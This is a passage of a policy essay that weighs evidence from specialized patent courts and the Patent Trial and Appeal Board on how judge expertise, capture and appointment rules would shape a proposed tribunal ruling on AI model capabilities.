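Schwartz (2008), in *Practice Makes Perfect?*, asked whether trial judges get better at claim construction with experience. The study covered 952 appeals from April 1996 to June 2007, nearly all from 453 district judges. The Federal Circuit overturned the result because of a claim construction error in 29.6% of judges' first appeals and in 27.8% of appeals from judges who had already been through five or more. The rate was 50% for judges with exactly four earlier appeals, but that group had only 30 cases. The number of patent lawsuits a judge had handled also made little difference. The rate was 26.3% for judges with ten or fewer and 27.1% for those with more than 150.

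Schwartz suggests that claim construction may be too indeterminate to learn, that trial judges may be unable or unwilling to learn it, or that the Federal Circuit teaches it badly. The judges may also have had too little practice. Fewer than half of them had a second appeal in the data, and none had more than 14 appeals in eleven years. Schwartz compared raw percentages without adjusting for differences between the cases that busy patent judges hear and those that other judges hear.

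Kesan and Ball (2011), in *Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication*, studied 809 appealed rulings on infringement, validity and claim construction from patent cases filed between 1995 and 2003. Their statistical model controlled for the district, the technology, the legal issue, and whether an appeals judge had dissented, which suggests a difficult case. For a typical infringement ruling, the model predicted a 26% chance of at least partial reversal if the judge had handled 11 patent cases and 19% if the judge had handled 60. Recent patent cases mattered more than old ones. Years on the bench made no difference, so what these judges learned seems to have been specific to patents.

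The benefit of experience also depended on the question. On claim construction, the predicted chance of reversal was 48% for judges with little recent patent work and 33% for those with much. On infringement, it was 45% and 15%. A judge deciding infringement asks whether a product does what the claim describes, which is fairly close to asking whether a model does what a capability threshold describes. Claim construction is more like working out what the threshold means. If the analogy holds, experience would help most in judging from the evidence whether a model meets the threshold.

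Kesan and Ball conclude that there is a "real but modest case" for a specialized patent trial court, which may slightly overstate the evidence. Averaged over all issues, a judge's experience did not change the chance of a complete reversal, and the model left most of the variation between cases unexplained. In the raw figures, the Federal Circuit fully affirmed 61% of rulings by the five most experienced judges and 62% of those by the hundred most experienced.

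Congress then tested specialization with the Patent Pilot Program, which ran from 2011 to 2021. As Semet describes in *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation*, the program steered patent cases toward volunteer judges in 14 district courts. Courts still assigned each new case at random, but a judge who had not volunteered could decline it, and it then went to one who had. More than 100 pilot judges handled thousands of cases. Federal Judicial Center data reported by MLex showed that their cases settled more often, reached trial an average of 15% faster, and led to fewer appeals. But the Federal Circuit affirmed pilot judges and other judges at about the same rate.

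The patent pilot program is the best real-world test of whether hearing many patent cases is enough to make judges more accurate, because its judges were not chosen for scientific training. The comparison is imperfect because other judges could choose which patent cases to keep. If they kept the easy ones, pilot judges who did equally well on appeal were performing better, since their cases were harder. The drop in appeals might mean that losing parties found the rulings more convincing, or only that more of them had settled.

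### What a reversal rate measures

All of these studies treat the Federal Circuit's decisions as correct. Moore gives an example of why that is risky. The court twice considered a patent on eyeglass frames with "greater than 3% elasticity". In 1996 it agreed with a trial judge in Maryland that the frames had to spring back by at least 3%. The next year, in a case from New York, it held that they had to spring back completely. Both panels were unanimous and relied on the same patent documents, and one judge sat on both. The New York trial judge had adopted the reading that the Federal Circuit approved a year earlier, yet that ruling would count as a mistake under Moore's method.

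A reversal rate can also change because appeals judges change their behavior. In Schwartz's data, it fell from 41.6% in 2004 to 19.4% in 2006. Trial judges probably didn't become twice as good at reading patents in two years. The Federal Circuit tried to clarify its method in 2005, and *Informal Deference*, a Northwestern law review article, describes appeals judges in the later period as deferring to trial judges in practice while officially deciding the question afresh.

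Lemley and Miller, in the *Texas Law Review*, studied trial judges who had sat temporarily on a Federal Circuit panel in a claim construction appeal. The Federal Circuit reversed these judges less often afterward. The evidence suggests that this was because the appeals judges had become more deferential to people they had worked with, not because the trial judges had learned from them how to read claims.

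The official standard of review also affects how often decisions are upheld. In Moore's figures, the Federal Circuit upheld 94% of jury findings on whether infringement was willful, compared with 80% of judges' findings. This gap is weak evidence that jurors are the better experts, because appeals judges defer heavily to juries on questions of fact, and a jury gives no reasons for them to criticize. *Empirical Analyses of Judicial Opinions* (2016) reviews such studies and explains that the choice of what to count also affects the result.

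If Congress created an AI tribunal and told the courts to defer to it, its reversal rate would probably also be low from the first year, whether or not its members understood AI. Its supporters could not fairly cite that rate as proof of competence.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can test judges with questions whose answers are already known. For *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues interviewed 400 state trial judges about four factors that the Supreme Court had suggested for screening scientific evidence. Most of the judges clearly understood peer review (71%) and general acceptance among scientists (82%). Only 6% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be one that a test could prove wrong. Only 4% clearly understood error rates, and a judge who does not understand them will have trouble with almost any AI evaluation.

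Judges who cannot explain a concept in an interview may still decide cases well. Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) tested something closer to actual judging in *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science*. They gave 144 Florida judges a summary of a harassment case in which an expert relied on an experiment. Some judges read about a sound experiment, and others read about one with a planted flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws did not affect whether the judges would admit the evidence.

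Neither study included specialists, but Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested several kinds of judges, usually at judicial conferences. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), they gave problems to 167 federal magistrate judges, who are generalists. In one problem, a barrel breaks loose at a warehouse and injures a passerby. Workers secure barrels carelessly one time in 1,000. A carelessly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time and a properly secured one 1% of the time. The judges had to estimate how likely it was that the workers had been careless.

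Out of 100,000 barrels, workers secure 100 carelessly, and 90 of those break loose. They secure the other 99,900 properly, and 999 of those break loose. The chance that a barrel that broke loose was carelessly secured is therefore 90 in 1,089, or about 8%. About 40% of the judges picked the right range, and about as many picked the highest, 76% to 100%. A judge who makes this mistake would also misread a positive result on a test for a rare AI capability, where false positives can easily outnumber true ones.

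In *Inside the Bankruptcy Judge's Mind* (2006), the same researchers later gave reasoning problems to bankruptcy judges, who hear only one kind of case. When the case file mentioned a legally irrelevant interest rate, the judges set their own rate closer to it. They also reacted differently to the same choice depending on whether the researchers described it as a gain or a loss. But they resisted some other influences, including the debtor's race.

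*The Hidden Judiciary* (2009) reports a test of administrative law judges, who work inside government agencies and often hear one type of claim for years. The test had three short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. On average, these judges solved fewer than half, much like generalist Florida judges who had taken the same test.

Bankruptcy judges surely know more bankruptcy law than other judges do. But hearing the same kind of case every day doesn't seem to make them less prone to ordinary errors of reasoning, at least on written problems that they answered quickly and without lawyers to correct them.

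### Training, repetition and neutral advice

The most direct evidence is for the benefit of repetition, which is small. Judges' repeated experience with patent cases makes the cases go somewhat faster and may reduce some kinds of error. An AI tribunal might not get this benefit. Kesan and Ball note that Federal Circuit judges see about 40 patent cases a year. A tribunal that heard three capability disputes a year, each about a new model and perhaps a new kind of test, would have little chance to learn from practice, so its members would need to be experts from the start.

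That makes training more important, and the kind of training probably matters most. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett tested students at the start of graduate school and again two years later. Psychology students had become much better at reasoning about statistics and research methods, and medical students somewhat better. Law and chemistry students had hardly improved. Psychologists and doctors have to draw conclusions from messy data about people, while chemists can usually control their experiments. AI evaluation is similarly messy, so a tribunal might gain more from a member who has designed tests than from one who has built models.

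In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, Michael Baye and Joshua Wright (2011) examined a decade of antitrust rulings and found that parties were less likely to appeal if the judge had taken a short course in basic economics. This benefit appeared only in simpler cases, and appeals are no better than reversals as a measure of whether a ruling was correct. Corporations had also helped pay for the courses, and such training can expose judges to capture by its funders.

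European patent courts would be the natural place to test whether scientific training makes judges more accurate. Germany's Federal Patent Court and the newer Unified Patent Court, which serves much of the European Union, both have scientists and engineers as judges. But there doesn't appear to be a published study comparing their accuracy with that of panels made up only of lawyers, and a fair one would be hard to design. Every Federal Patent Court panel that hears a challenge to a patent's validity includes technical judges, so there are no lawyer-only panels for comparison. The Unified Patent Court's local divisions sometimes sit without a technical judge, but they add one when a party asks or when they take up validity, so the cases heard with a technical judge differ from the start from those heard without one.

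Neutral advice is the least tested of the three. *Judging Patents*, a law review article, considers using technically trained magistrate judges and staff to bring scientific knowledge into ordinary courts. Judges rarely appoint their own experts, so no one has been able to compare many cases with and without them. The idea is still attractive because an adviser can be an expert on the exact question in dispute, while a permanent judge with a degree in one field will face cases from others. But a judge who can't spot a missing control group may also be unable to tell when the adviser is wrong.

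There is modest evidence that judges decide technical cases more accurately with repeated practice, and somewhat better, though indirect, evidence that training in statistics and research methods helps. There is very little evidence that judges become more accurate just because Congress sends them all the cases on one subject.

### Scoring capability findings later

People can check a ruling on an AI model's capabilities by continuing to test the model, whereas no experiment can establish what "elasticity" means in a patent. If a tribunal finds that a model cannot do the work of a competent AI research engineer, and six months later another team gets the same model to do it under the conditions the threshold allows, then the tribunal was wrong.

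A finding that the model *can* do the work is harder to disprove, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. The scorers would need a stopping rule, such as a fixed budget for later testing. They would also need access to restricted models, because scoring only the models still on the market would miss every model the tribunal had wrongly removed.

To compare types of judges, researchers could give several panels the same evidence, limited to what was available on the day of the decision. Some panels would consist of generalist judges, some of generalists with a neutral adviser, and some would include technical members. Each panel would give a probability that the model has the capability, since a yes or no would not show how sure the members are. A common way to grade such answers is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability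 and the outcome, counted as 1 if the model had the capability and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A panel that said 80% about a capable model would score 0.04 on that case, and one that said 30% would score 0.49.

The biggest obstacle to comparing the accuracy of specialist and generalist panels is the small number of cases. If one kind of panel is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, researchers would need about 290 cases for each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if both kinds judged the same cases, but no government is likely to make hundreds of capability determinations soon. Researchers could instead take the test results that were available when an older model was new, remove the model's name, and ask the panels to predict what later testing found. This would be fairly cheap, and researchers could do it before Congress creates a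 tribunal.

Later tests still could not settle some questions, such as which baseline the government should have used in the Fable 5 dispute. That choice depends on the rule's purpose, and engineers have no better claim to make it than anyone else.

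## One appeals court for one subject: the Federal Circuit

Congress created the Federal Circuit mainly to make patent rulings more consistent, though it also hoped to make them more expert. Before 1982, appeals from patent trials went to regional courts of appeals. *The Federal Circuit* (Dreyfuss, 1989) cites figures for 1945 to 1957 that show how far those courts diverged. Judges in the Fifth Circuit, which then ran from Texas to Florida, were twice as likely to find a patent valid and infringed as judges in the Seventh, based in Chicago. Judges in the Seventh were almost four times as likely to enforce a patent as judges in the Second, based in New York.

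Sometimes two courts disagreed about the same patent. The Fifth Circuit upheld William Graham's patent on a plow in the 1950s, and in 1964 the Eighth Circuit held it invalid. The Supreme Court took that case and agreed with the Eighth Circuit, but it reviewed few patent rulings. Patent owners therefore had reason to go *forum shopping*, filing suit wherever the judges were friendliest.

Patent lawyers complained to the Hruska Commission, which was studying the overloaded federal appeals courts. In a survey they presented, 48% of the 240 patent attorneys who responded called differences in how the regional courts applied the law a major problem. In 1975 the commission agreed that patent law had a problem but rejected a separate patent court. It preferred a national appeals court that would take difficult questions from the regional ones. After several more years of lobbying, Congress created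 the patent court anyway.

### How the channel works

Patent suits begin in ordinary district courts, but appeals go to the Federal Circuit in Washington, which also hears appeals from the Patent and Trademark Office. The only court above it is the Supreme Court, which chooses which cases to hear.

Congress had trouble defining which cases should go to the Federal Circuit. In *Christianson v. Colt* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Circuit could hear an appeal only if patent law was part of the plaintiff's own claim. A dispute over a patent license could therefore stay in state court as a contract case, even if it raised the same technical questions as a patent suit. In 2002 the Court held that a defendant's patent counterclaim was not enough either, and in 2011 Congress amended the law to bring most such cases back to the Federal Circuit. When a patent case also raises another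 issue, such as copyright, the Federal Circuit decides the whole appeal but generally follows the regional appeals court's law on that issue.

Sending AI disputes to a single court would create the same difficulty in borderline cases. Suppose a customer sues a developer for breach of contract because a model is no longer available, and the developer responds that a capability determination required it to withdraw the model. The judge may have to decide whether the determination was lawful, even if Congress meant another court to decide that question.

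The president nominates Federal Circuit judges and the Senate confirms them, as with other federal appeals judges. They serve for life, so no agency head can replace them. The law does not require a scientific background, and most of the early judges had none. By May 1987, according to Dreyfuss, 18 people had served on the court. Half came from the Court of Claims, which mostly handled claims for money against the government, and six came from an older patent court. Of the other three, only Pauline Newman had been a chemist and patent attorney.

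The court assigned patent cases to judges whether or not they knew patents, but technical assistants read every opinion before publication. Experience still seems to have mattered in the hard cases. In 71 patent cases that divided the judges, Newman and the veterans of the older patent court wrote 49 of the opinions. But Dreyfuss concluded that the benefits of specialization came mostly from giving the judges the right mix of cases rather than from who the judges were.

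Besides patent cases, the court hears appeals about customs duties, government contracts, the firing of federal employees and, since 1988, veterans' benefits. The Senate committee behind the 1982 law wanted enough variety in its cases "to prevent any special interest from dominating" the court.

### What changed after 1982

Patents became much harder to invalidate in the early 1980s. In *The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's Impact on Patent Litigation*, Henry and Turner (2006) looked for sudden changes in trial and appeal decisions from 1953 to 2002. They estimated that the probability of a trial court upholding a patent rose by 26 percentage points in 1982, and that the probability of the appeals court declining to affirm a ruling of invalidity rose by 29 points in 1983.

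The new court's rules help explain the jump. A patent is invalid if the invention would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field, and judges looking back at a simple invention often thought it was. The Federal Circuit told them to consider more objective evidence first, such as whether the product sold well because of the invention or met a need that others had long failed to meet. It also required clear and convincing evidence to invalidate a patent, and made orders to stop infringing easier to get. One such order forced Kodak out of instant cameras in 1986, at a cost of $494 million.

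Henry and Turner could count only disputes that reached a decision, but a 26-point jump that coincides with the new court is hard to dismiss. The jump doesn't prove that the court was biased, because the regional courts may have been too hostile to patents before. Better evidence of harm comes from *The Federal Circuit Enriched Patent Owners Without Eliciting Better Inventions*, an economic study which suggests that the public paid more for about the same inventions. It associates the court's shift toward patent owners between 1983 and 1985 with an 11.7% rise in the commercial value of patents, but finds no significant improvement in the technology they covered.

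The court's results are less impressive on uniformity, its original purpose. *The Economics of a Centralized Judiciary* (Atkinson, Marco and Turner, 2008) compares trial rulings from different regions. Before 1982, similar patents were 52 percentage points more likely to survive in the most generous region than in the strictest. Afterward the gap was 25 points, even though every trial judge now answered to the same appeals court. The paper describes its evidence of increased uniformity as weak.

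They also found a pattern of forum shopping through 1977. If the courts in a patent owner's home region were 10 points more favorable than the national average, the owner was 5 to 9 points more likely to sue there. The pattern disappeared after 1977, five years before the Federal Circuit existed. Atkinson and his colleagues suggest that patent owners expected the new court, but this seems unlikely because the latest official recommendation in 1977 was against creating one. The New York City Bar Association's *Should Patent Jurisdiction Be Removed from the Jurisdiction of the Federal Circuit* (2023) cites scholars who doubt that forum shopping was ever a real problem.

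If forum shopping did disappear at the appeals level, it came back at the trial level. Patent owners increasingly sue in a few favorite districts in Texas and Delaware, some of which have sought patent cases, according to *Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy* (2026). The Federal Circuit helped make this possible by ruling in 1990 that a patent owner could sue a company almost anywhere the company did business. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading of the statute until 2017, in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods*.

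For years the Supreme Court mostly left the Federal Circuit alone. Duffy (2010), in *The Federal Circuit in the Shadow of the Solicitor General*, dates the Court's renewed interest in patents to about 1994. Dreyfuss (2010), in *The Federal Circuit as an Institution*, observes that by 2010 the justices had spent a decade reversing a very high percentage of the Federal Circuit's patent decisions. In the term that ended in 2014, they reviewed six and fully upheld one. However, the Supreme Court reverses about 70% of the decisions it reviews from all courts, because it seldom takes a case just to agree with the judges below. The number of errors the justices found is less worrying than how long those errors lasted.

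### How a single-subject court can be captured

Capture can happen without bribes or even bad faith. In *Judicial Specialization, Litigant Influence, and Substantive Policy*, Baum traces it to the concentration of cases. An insurance company has little reason to care who becomes a judge in any one district, because that judge will hear few of its cases. If a single court heard every insurance case in the country, insurers would care a great deal about each appointment. Officials might also think it natural to consult insurers, who know the field.

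Revesz, in *Specialized Courts and the Administrative Lawmaking System*, shows how this could work. Bar associations review candidates for federal judgeships. New York City's bar association sent candidates for the ordinary courts to a committee drawn from across the profession, but sent candidates for the Federal Circuit to its patent committee. An industry that wanted influence could place a few sympathetic lawyers on the patent committee far more easily than on the general one.

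The government can influence a specialized court more directly, because the Justice Department both defends agencies in court and helps choose judges. When it considers a candidate for a generalist court, it has to balance their views on many subjects, such as crime and pollution, but for a court with one subject it can look for someone who agrees with the agency on that subject. Revesz quotes Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, who wrote in 1985 that it is "easier to predict how someone will decide cases in his specialty" than across all subjects. When the forerunner of today's Tax Court opened in 1924, five of its first 12 members came directly from the Treasury or its lawyers' office, and three more had worked there earlier.

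Once appointed, the judges see the same litigants repeatedly. A company with 40 cases can settle the ones that might produce a precedent that hurts it and pursue the ones with favorable facts. Its lawyers also learn which arguments the judges like. An opponent with one case has to argue whatever facts it has before judges it has never met.

The judges may also come to identify with the field, even if nobody lobbies them. William Landes and Posner argued in their 2003 book on the economics of intellectual property that a specialized court is more likely than a generalist one to adopt a mission, and that the Federal Circuit's mission was to promote technology by strengthening patents. Dreyfuss had similarly warned that judges who see only patent cases can encourage invention only by rewarding patent owners, even though competition also drives invention.

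Finally, no other court decides the same questions, so mistakes are harder to notice. When one regional appeals court disagrees with another, its judges have to explain why. Judges elsewhere can compare the two arguments, and sometimes how the two rules worked out. The Supreme Court can also see from the split that the question is difficult. Revesz accepts that for some questions, such as which side of the road to drive on, having a single answer matters more than which answer it is. He thinks the more important questions usually need a good answer, and that a court deciding them alone is less likely to find one.

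The law on obviousness is the standard example. For years the Federal Circuit held that a combination of known parts was obvious only if the challenger could point to a teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine them. The Supreme Court rejected this rigid use of the test in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about adding an electronic sensor to an adjustable gas pedal. The Cato Institute's *Bring Appellate Competition Back to Patent Law* argues that another appeals court would probably have reached a better rule and prompted the justices to step in sooner. Instead, the problem lasted almost a quarter century. No one can know whether a rival court would have done this, but the 27-year wait for *TC Heartland* supports the argument.

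In *Rethinking Patent Law's Uniformity Principle*, Nard and Duffy (2007) propose letting at least one more appeals court hear patent cases. They argue that Congress was right to want fewer than 13 such courts, but that the best number may be more than one. Two courts could disagree without recreating the old patchwork of conflicting law. Congress would still have to stop litigants from choosing between them. It could assign appeals at random, but then a company planning a product would not know which court's law would apply.

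### The Commerce Court, 1910 to 1913

The most notorious failure among American specialized courts was the Commerce Court. Congress created it in 1910 to hear every challenge to the orders of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that controlled what railroads could charge for shipping goods. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Commerce Court, 1910-1913*, its five judges served staggered terms of up to five years. They also held seats on the regional appeals courts, to which they would return.

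Opponents predicted that the Commerce Court would favor the railroads. It soon overturned several important orders of the commission, and critics felt vindicated. The Supreme Court reversed it in nine of the first 11 cases it reviewed, and in 13 of 22 overall. In 1912 the House impeached one of the judges, Robert Archbald, on charges that included soliciting gifts from litigants and lawyers. The Senate removed him in January 1913 (Annenberg Classroom, *Commerce Court Judge Is Impeached, Convicted*). President William Howard Taft had vetoed two bills to abolish the court, but Woodrow Wilson approved a third, and the cases went back to the district courts.

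It isn't clear that the railroads had captured the court as a whole. Revesz quotes the legal scholars Felix Frankfurter and James Landis, who praised the judges' "courage and disinterestedness" but not their legal wisdom. On that view, the judges were too quick to overrule an agency that the public trusted more than it trusted courts. Staffing the court with generalists on loan, a common suggestion for keeping a specialized court honest, did not help.

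The Commerce Court had no other work to build a reputation on, so people judged it entirely by which side won. A new AI court would have the same problem. If it struck down the first few capability determinations it reviewed, many people would conclude that developers controlled it, however good its reasons, while developers would say the same of the government if it upheld them all.

### The case for the Federal Circuit

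Dreyfuss replies to the capture theory by distinguishing "balanced" specialized courts, where well-organized groups face each other, from "imbalanced" ones, where one litigant or a close-knit group faces scattered and poorly represented opponents. She considers the Federal Circuit fairly balanced in patent cases. A large company usually owns patents and also makes products that might infringe other companies' patents. It can't easily predict which side of a legal question will suit it, so it has little reason to push the law in one direction.

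She admits that the court came to favor patent owners but thinks it was following a national trend. Congress and the antitrust authorities also became keener on rewarding innovation in the 1980s. Some of the court's early rules hurt owners. For example, if an applicant hid important information from the Patent Office, the court would refuse to enforce any part of the patent.

Two decades later, Dreyfuss still saw no capture. Tushnet (2009) records in notes on one of her talks that, if anything, she worried that too few appointees had patent experience. Rader, who sat on the Federal Circuit, questions in *Specialized Courts* whether the label "specialized" fits. He could point to the court's work on trade, tax and government employment.

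Gugliuzza accepts part of this defense. He finds the court's decisions fairly even between patent owners and the companies they accuse, but argues that a different interest group captured the court and that this group doesn't much care about reducing the social cost of patent litigation. That description fits patent lawyers, who earn fees whichever side wins. Baum had also counted the specialized bar as a separate interest group.

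The Federal Circuit's defenders are probably right that no group of litigants captured it. But the court still changed patent law a great deal in a few years, even though its caseload was varied and the opposing litigants were equally strong. The court's mission seems a better explanation for this change than capture.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Appeals over AI capabilities would lack the balance that Dreyfuss relied on. A few developers would face the same government in case after case. Rivals might sometimes side with the government, since a developer can gain when officials restrict a competitor's model. But most would have reason to keep quiet, because if they argue for a strict reading of a threshold, officials may apply it to their own models a few months later.

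A closer match is the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, the older patent court that Congress merged into the Federal Circuit. It heard appeals from inventors whose applications the Patent Office had rejected. Inventors who received patents that the office should have refused had no reason to appeal, so the only mistakes the judges saw were wrongful refusals. In every case, a patent lawyer argued for granting a patent, against an agency that seemed to care less than most about influencing the courts. Dreyfuss notes that Baum's study of the court found that specialization did change the pattern of its decisions.

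Capability appeals would have the same gap. A developer will appeal if officials wrongly restrict its model. If officials wrongly clear a dangerous one, the developer has no reason to appeal, and the people at risk may not know about it. Even if they do, they may be unable to show the kind of specific injury that federal law requires to sue. One remedy would be an independent public office with access to the test results and a right to appeal when the government declines to act. Without something like it, judges would hardly ever hear the argument that officials had been too lenient.

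It's hard to say which way such a court would lean. Unlike the Patent Office, the government would care a great deal about winning, and it would choose the judges. The developers would have the best experts and would appear often enough to learn what persuades the court. These pressures might partly cancel out. But the government and a developer can want the same thing, such as the quick release of a model that officials hope to use, and then there may be no appeal.

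The other large difference is the number of cases. Patent owners and their opponents start between 3,000 and 4,000 suits a year, and Dreyfuss credits the Federal Circuit's grasp of patent law largely to the number of appeals it hears. With only a few AI capability cases a year, judges would get little practice and have too little to do.

Congress could borrow judges from other courts, as it did in 1942 for the Emergency Court of Appeals, which reviewed wartime price controls. The Chief Justice chose its members from sitting federal judges. Such an arrangement suits a subject that produces few cases but needs uniform answers. But Congress also set a harsh deadline, giving businesses 30 days to challenge a price regulation in that court. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court held that a business that had not done so could not argue that the regulation was invalid, even as a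 defense in a criminal trial. Under that rule, an AI developer would have a month to gather its technical evidence or permanently lose the right to contest the regulation.

The loss of rival rulings would matter more for some AI questions than for others. Whether a particular model has crossed a threshold needs a single national answer, since a company can't sensibly offer an online model in Chicago and withhold it in New York. A second court's view would be more useful on what the threshold means, as with the choice of baseline in the Fable 5 dispute.

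Revesz proposes putting technical expertise at the fact-finding level and leaving appeals to the generalist regional courts, roughly as Congress has done with the Tax Court. For AI, a specialized body would determine what a model can do, and ordinary appeals courts would decide how the law applies. This would preserve some competition between courts over what a threshold means, although with so few cases a second court might not reach the same question for years. The design would offer less protection against a biased fact-finder, because the appeals judges would normally defer to its technical findings.

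## Expert judges inside an agency: the Patent Trial and Appeal Board

Congress has already tried putting technical experts below the appeals court in patent disputes. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board opened in 2012 inside the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). By law its judges must have legal knowledge and scientific ability, and they decide whether the office should have granted a patent. The Federal Circuit upholds most of their decisions. But the judges work for the USPTO's Director, a political appointee, and in 2025 the Director began stopping a large share of challenges before the judges could rule on them.

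### From petition to appeal

Anyone except the owner can file a petition against a patent. In the usual procedure, *inter partes review*, the challenger may argue only that the invention was not new or was obvious, and may rely only on earlier patents and printed publications. A broader procedure is available for the first nine months after the grant. The petition must set out the challenger's whole case, normally with a sworn statement from a technical expert.

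The patent owner can file a response, and the office then has three months to decide whether to open a case, a step called *institution*. The office may open a case only if the challenger has a reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one of the patent's claims. It can still decline cases that meet this standard, and nobody can appeal the decision. Congress gave this power to the Director, but from the start directors delegated it to the board's judges.

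If the case goes ahead, three judges hear it. One usually does most of the writing, and any of them can dissent, according to Wright's (2022) testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), *Patent Trial and Appeal Board*. The two sides exchange expert statements, question each other's experts under oath, and argue before the panel. The judges must give a written decision within a year of institution, or within 18 months for good cause. A normal case takes about a year and a half from petition to decision.

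The losing side can appeal to the Federal Circuit, which reviews the board's factual findings only for substantial evidence.

Two features of this procedure would help in AI disputes. First, the parties build the record in front of judges who can understand it. Anthropic could have submitted its tests of weaker models as evidence, and the government's experts would have had to answer questions about their own tests. Second, because anyone can file a petition, a research group could challenge a finding that a model is safe to release. But the group might not be able to appeal the board's decision in court. In 2014 the Federal Circuit dismissed an appeal by Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit that had challenged a stem cell patent through an older procedure, because the patent had not injured the group.

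Challengers filed 1,433 petitions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics 2025 End of Year Outcome Roundup* (2025). The judges issued final decisions on 387 petitions that year. They rejected every claim they reviewed in 250 of those decisions, some in 75, and none in 62.

Rice, Klodowski and colleagues (2026), in *Federal Circuit PTAB Appeal Statistics for December 2025*, counted 1,569 appeals from these proceedings through February 2026. The Federal Circuit upheld the board on every issue in 75% of them and rejected its decision on every issue in 12%. It upheld around two-thirds of district courts' patent rulings, according to Sterne Kessler's *2025 Federal Circuit IP Appeals Data and Trends*. Like other reversal rates, these are weak evidence of accuracy, but they suggest that an appeals court can work with an expert board without constantly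 redoing its work.

### Oil States: whether an agency may decide

Oil States Energy Services owned a patent on equipment that protects wellheads during fracking. It sued a competitor, Greene's Energy Group, and the trial judge interpreted the patent in Oil States' favor. Greene's had also petitioned the board, whose judges disagreed with the trial judge and found the disputed claims invalid. Oil States argued that a patent is private property, so only a real court, with a jury if the owner wants one, can take it away.

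The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two in *Oil States v. Greene's Energy Group* (2018). Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a patent is a right the government grants, and that Congress may let the agency that granted it reconsider the grant. He called the holding narrow and did not say whether an agency could also decide infringement cases.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, dissented. He pointed out that the Director supervises the board's judges and chooses which of them hear a case. If the Director dislikes the result, he can add more judges and have the case reheard. Life tenure protects federal judges from this kind of pressure, and Gorsuch thought a patent owner was entitled to a judge with that protection.

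Under *Oil States*, Congress would have the strongest case for an agency tribunal on AI if it first required a government license to release powerful models, because the tribunal would then be reconsidering something the government had granted. Without a license requirement, a developer could argue that it needed no permission to sell software and that only a court can stop it. Letting the tribunal impose fines would be even harder to defend, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that some penalties require a jury.

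### Arthrex: who can overrule the experts

Three years later the Court considered whether the board's judges had too much independence. Smith & Nephew, a medical device company, had persuaded a panel to reject claims in a surgical patent owned by its competitor Arthrex. On appeal, Arthrex challenged how the judges were appointed.

The Constitution requires the president to nominate, and the Senate to confirm, *principal officers*, the most senior federal officials. The head of a department can appoint *inferior officers* alone, but someone more senior must supervise their work. The Secretary of Commerce appointed the patent judges, yet no one else in the executive branch could overturn their final decisions. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this arrangement was unconstitutional and 7–2 that the remedy was to let the Director review the decisions, as SCOTUSblog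 reported.

Government lawyers argued that the Director already had enough control, partly because he could choose judges likely to decide a case his way. Roberts, writing for the Court, replied, "That is not the solution. It is the problem" (quoted in Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Rules PTAB Decisions Subject to Discretionary Review by PTO Director*). According to the U.S. Supreme Court (2021), a hand-picked panel gives the parties neither an impartial decision by experts nor an open decision that an accountable official has to defend.

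Elkins (2023) reads *Arthrex* as part of the Court's wider effort to expand the president's control over agencies. The decision limits what Congress can do with an AI tribunal inside the executive branch. Scientists on the tribunal can make final decisions only if the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. Otherwise, a confirmed official must be able to overrule them, including on technical questions that the official may not understand. The Director now rehears cases without deferring to the panel.

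In practice, the official with the last word may not have been confirmed by the Senate. When Arthrex requested the Director's review, the post was vacant, and Drew Hirshfeld, a career official who was filling in, denied the request. In 2022 the Federal Circuit held that he had the authority to do so.

### Extra judges and management comments

The office had already added judges to a panel in the way Gorsuch warned about. A company that has missed the deadline to challenge a patent can sometimes join an existing case. The board's judges disagreed about whether a company could use this rule to join its own earlier case and add new arguments. In a dispute between two makers of electric motors, Nidec and Broad Ocean, the panel ruled two to one that Broad Ocean could not. Broad Ocean asked for a rehearing, the office added two judges, and the larger panel ruled three to two that it could.

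The Federal Circuit decided the case on other grounds in 2017, but two of its judges wrote separately to question the practice. In 2020, in a case between Facebook and Windy City Innovations, the court agreed with the two board judges whom the larger panel had outvoted, holding that the law plainly did not let a company join its own case.

PTAB managers told GAO that they had on rare occasions expanded panels to keep decisions consistent, but no longer did so. They also admitted that in rare cases they had replaced judges who disagreed with a decision or would not follow agency policy. Wright reports that in those cases they told the parties the judge was "unavailable".

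In early 2022, GAO surveyed all 234 judges below the board's top management, and 204 replied. Three-quarters said that oversight by directors and managers had affected their independence, and 24% called the effect large. Among those who handled challenges to existing patents, 67% had felt pressure to change some part of a decision because of Management Review, in which managers commented on draft decisions before the parties saw them. The comments were usually optional, but a judge who refused a mandatory one could get a worse performance rating. The process began informally in 2017, and the office did not publish its policy on it until May 2022.

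The survey doesn't show how many decisions came out differently. Some effects on "independence" may have been harmless, such as having to follow a colleague's precedent. Some judges told GAO that managers rarely interfered with decisions about whether an invention was patentable and had more influence over whether to open a case. Still, these are the judges' own accounts, and the response rate was high.

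The office responded by making Management Review optional in May 2022, according to GAO's *Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2022). A 2024 rule then barred the Director and other managers from involvement in a panel's decision before the panel issues it. But the rule did not stop the Director from taking back the decision on whether a panel would get the case.

### The Director takes over institution

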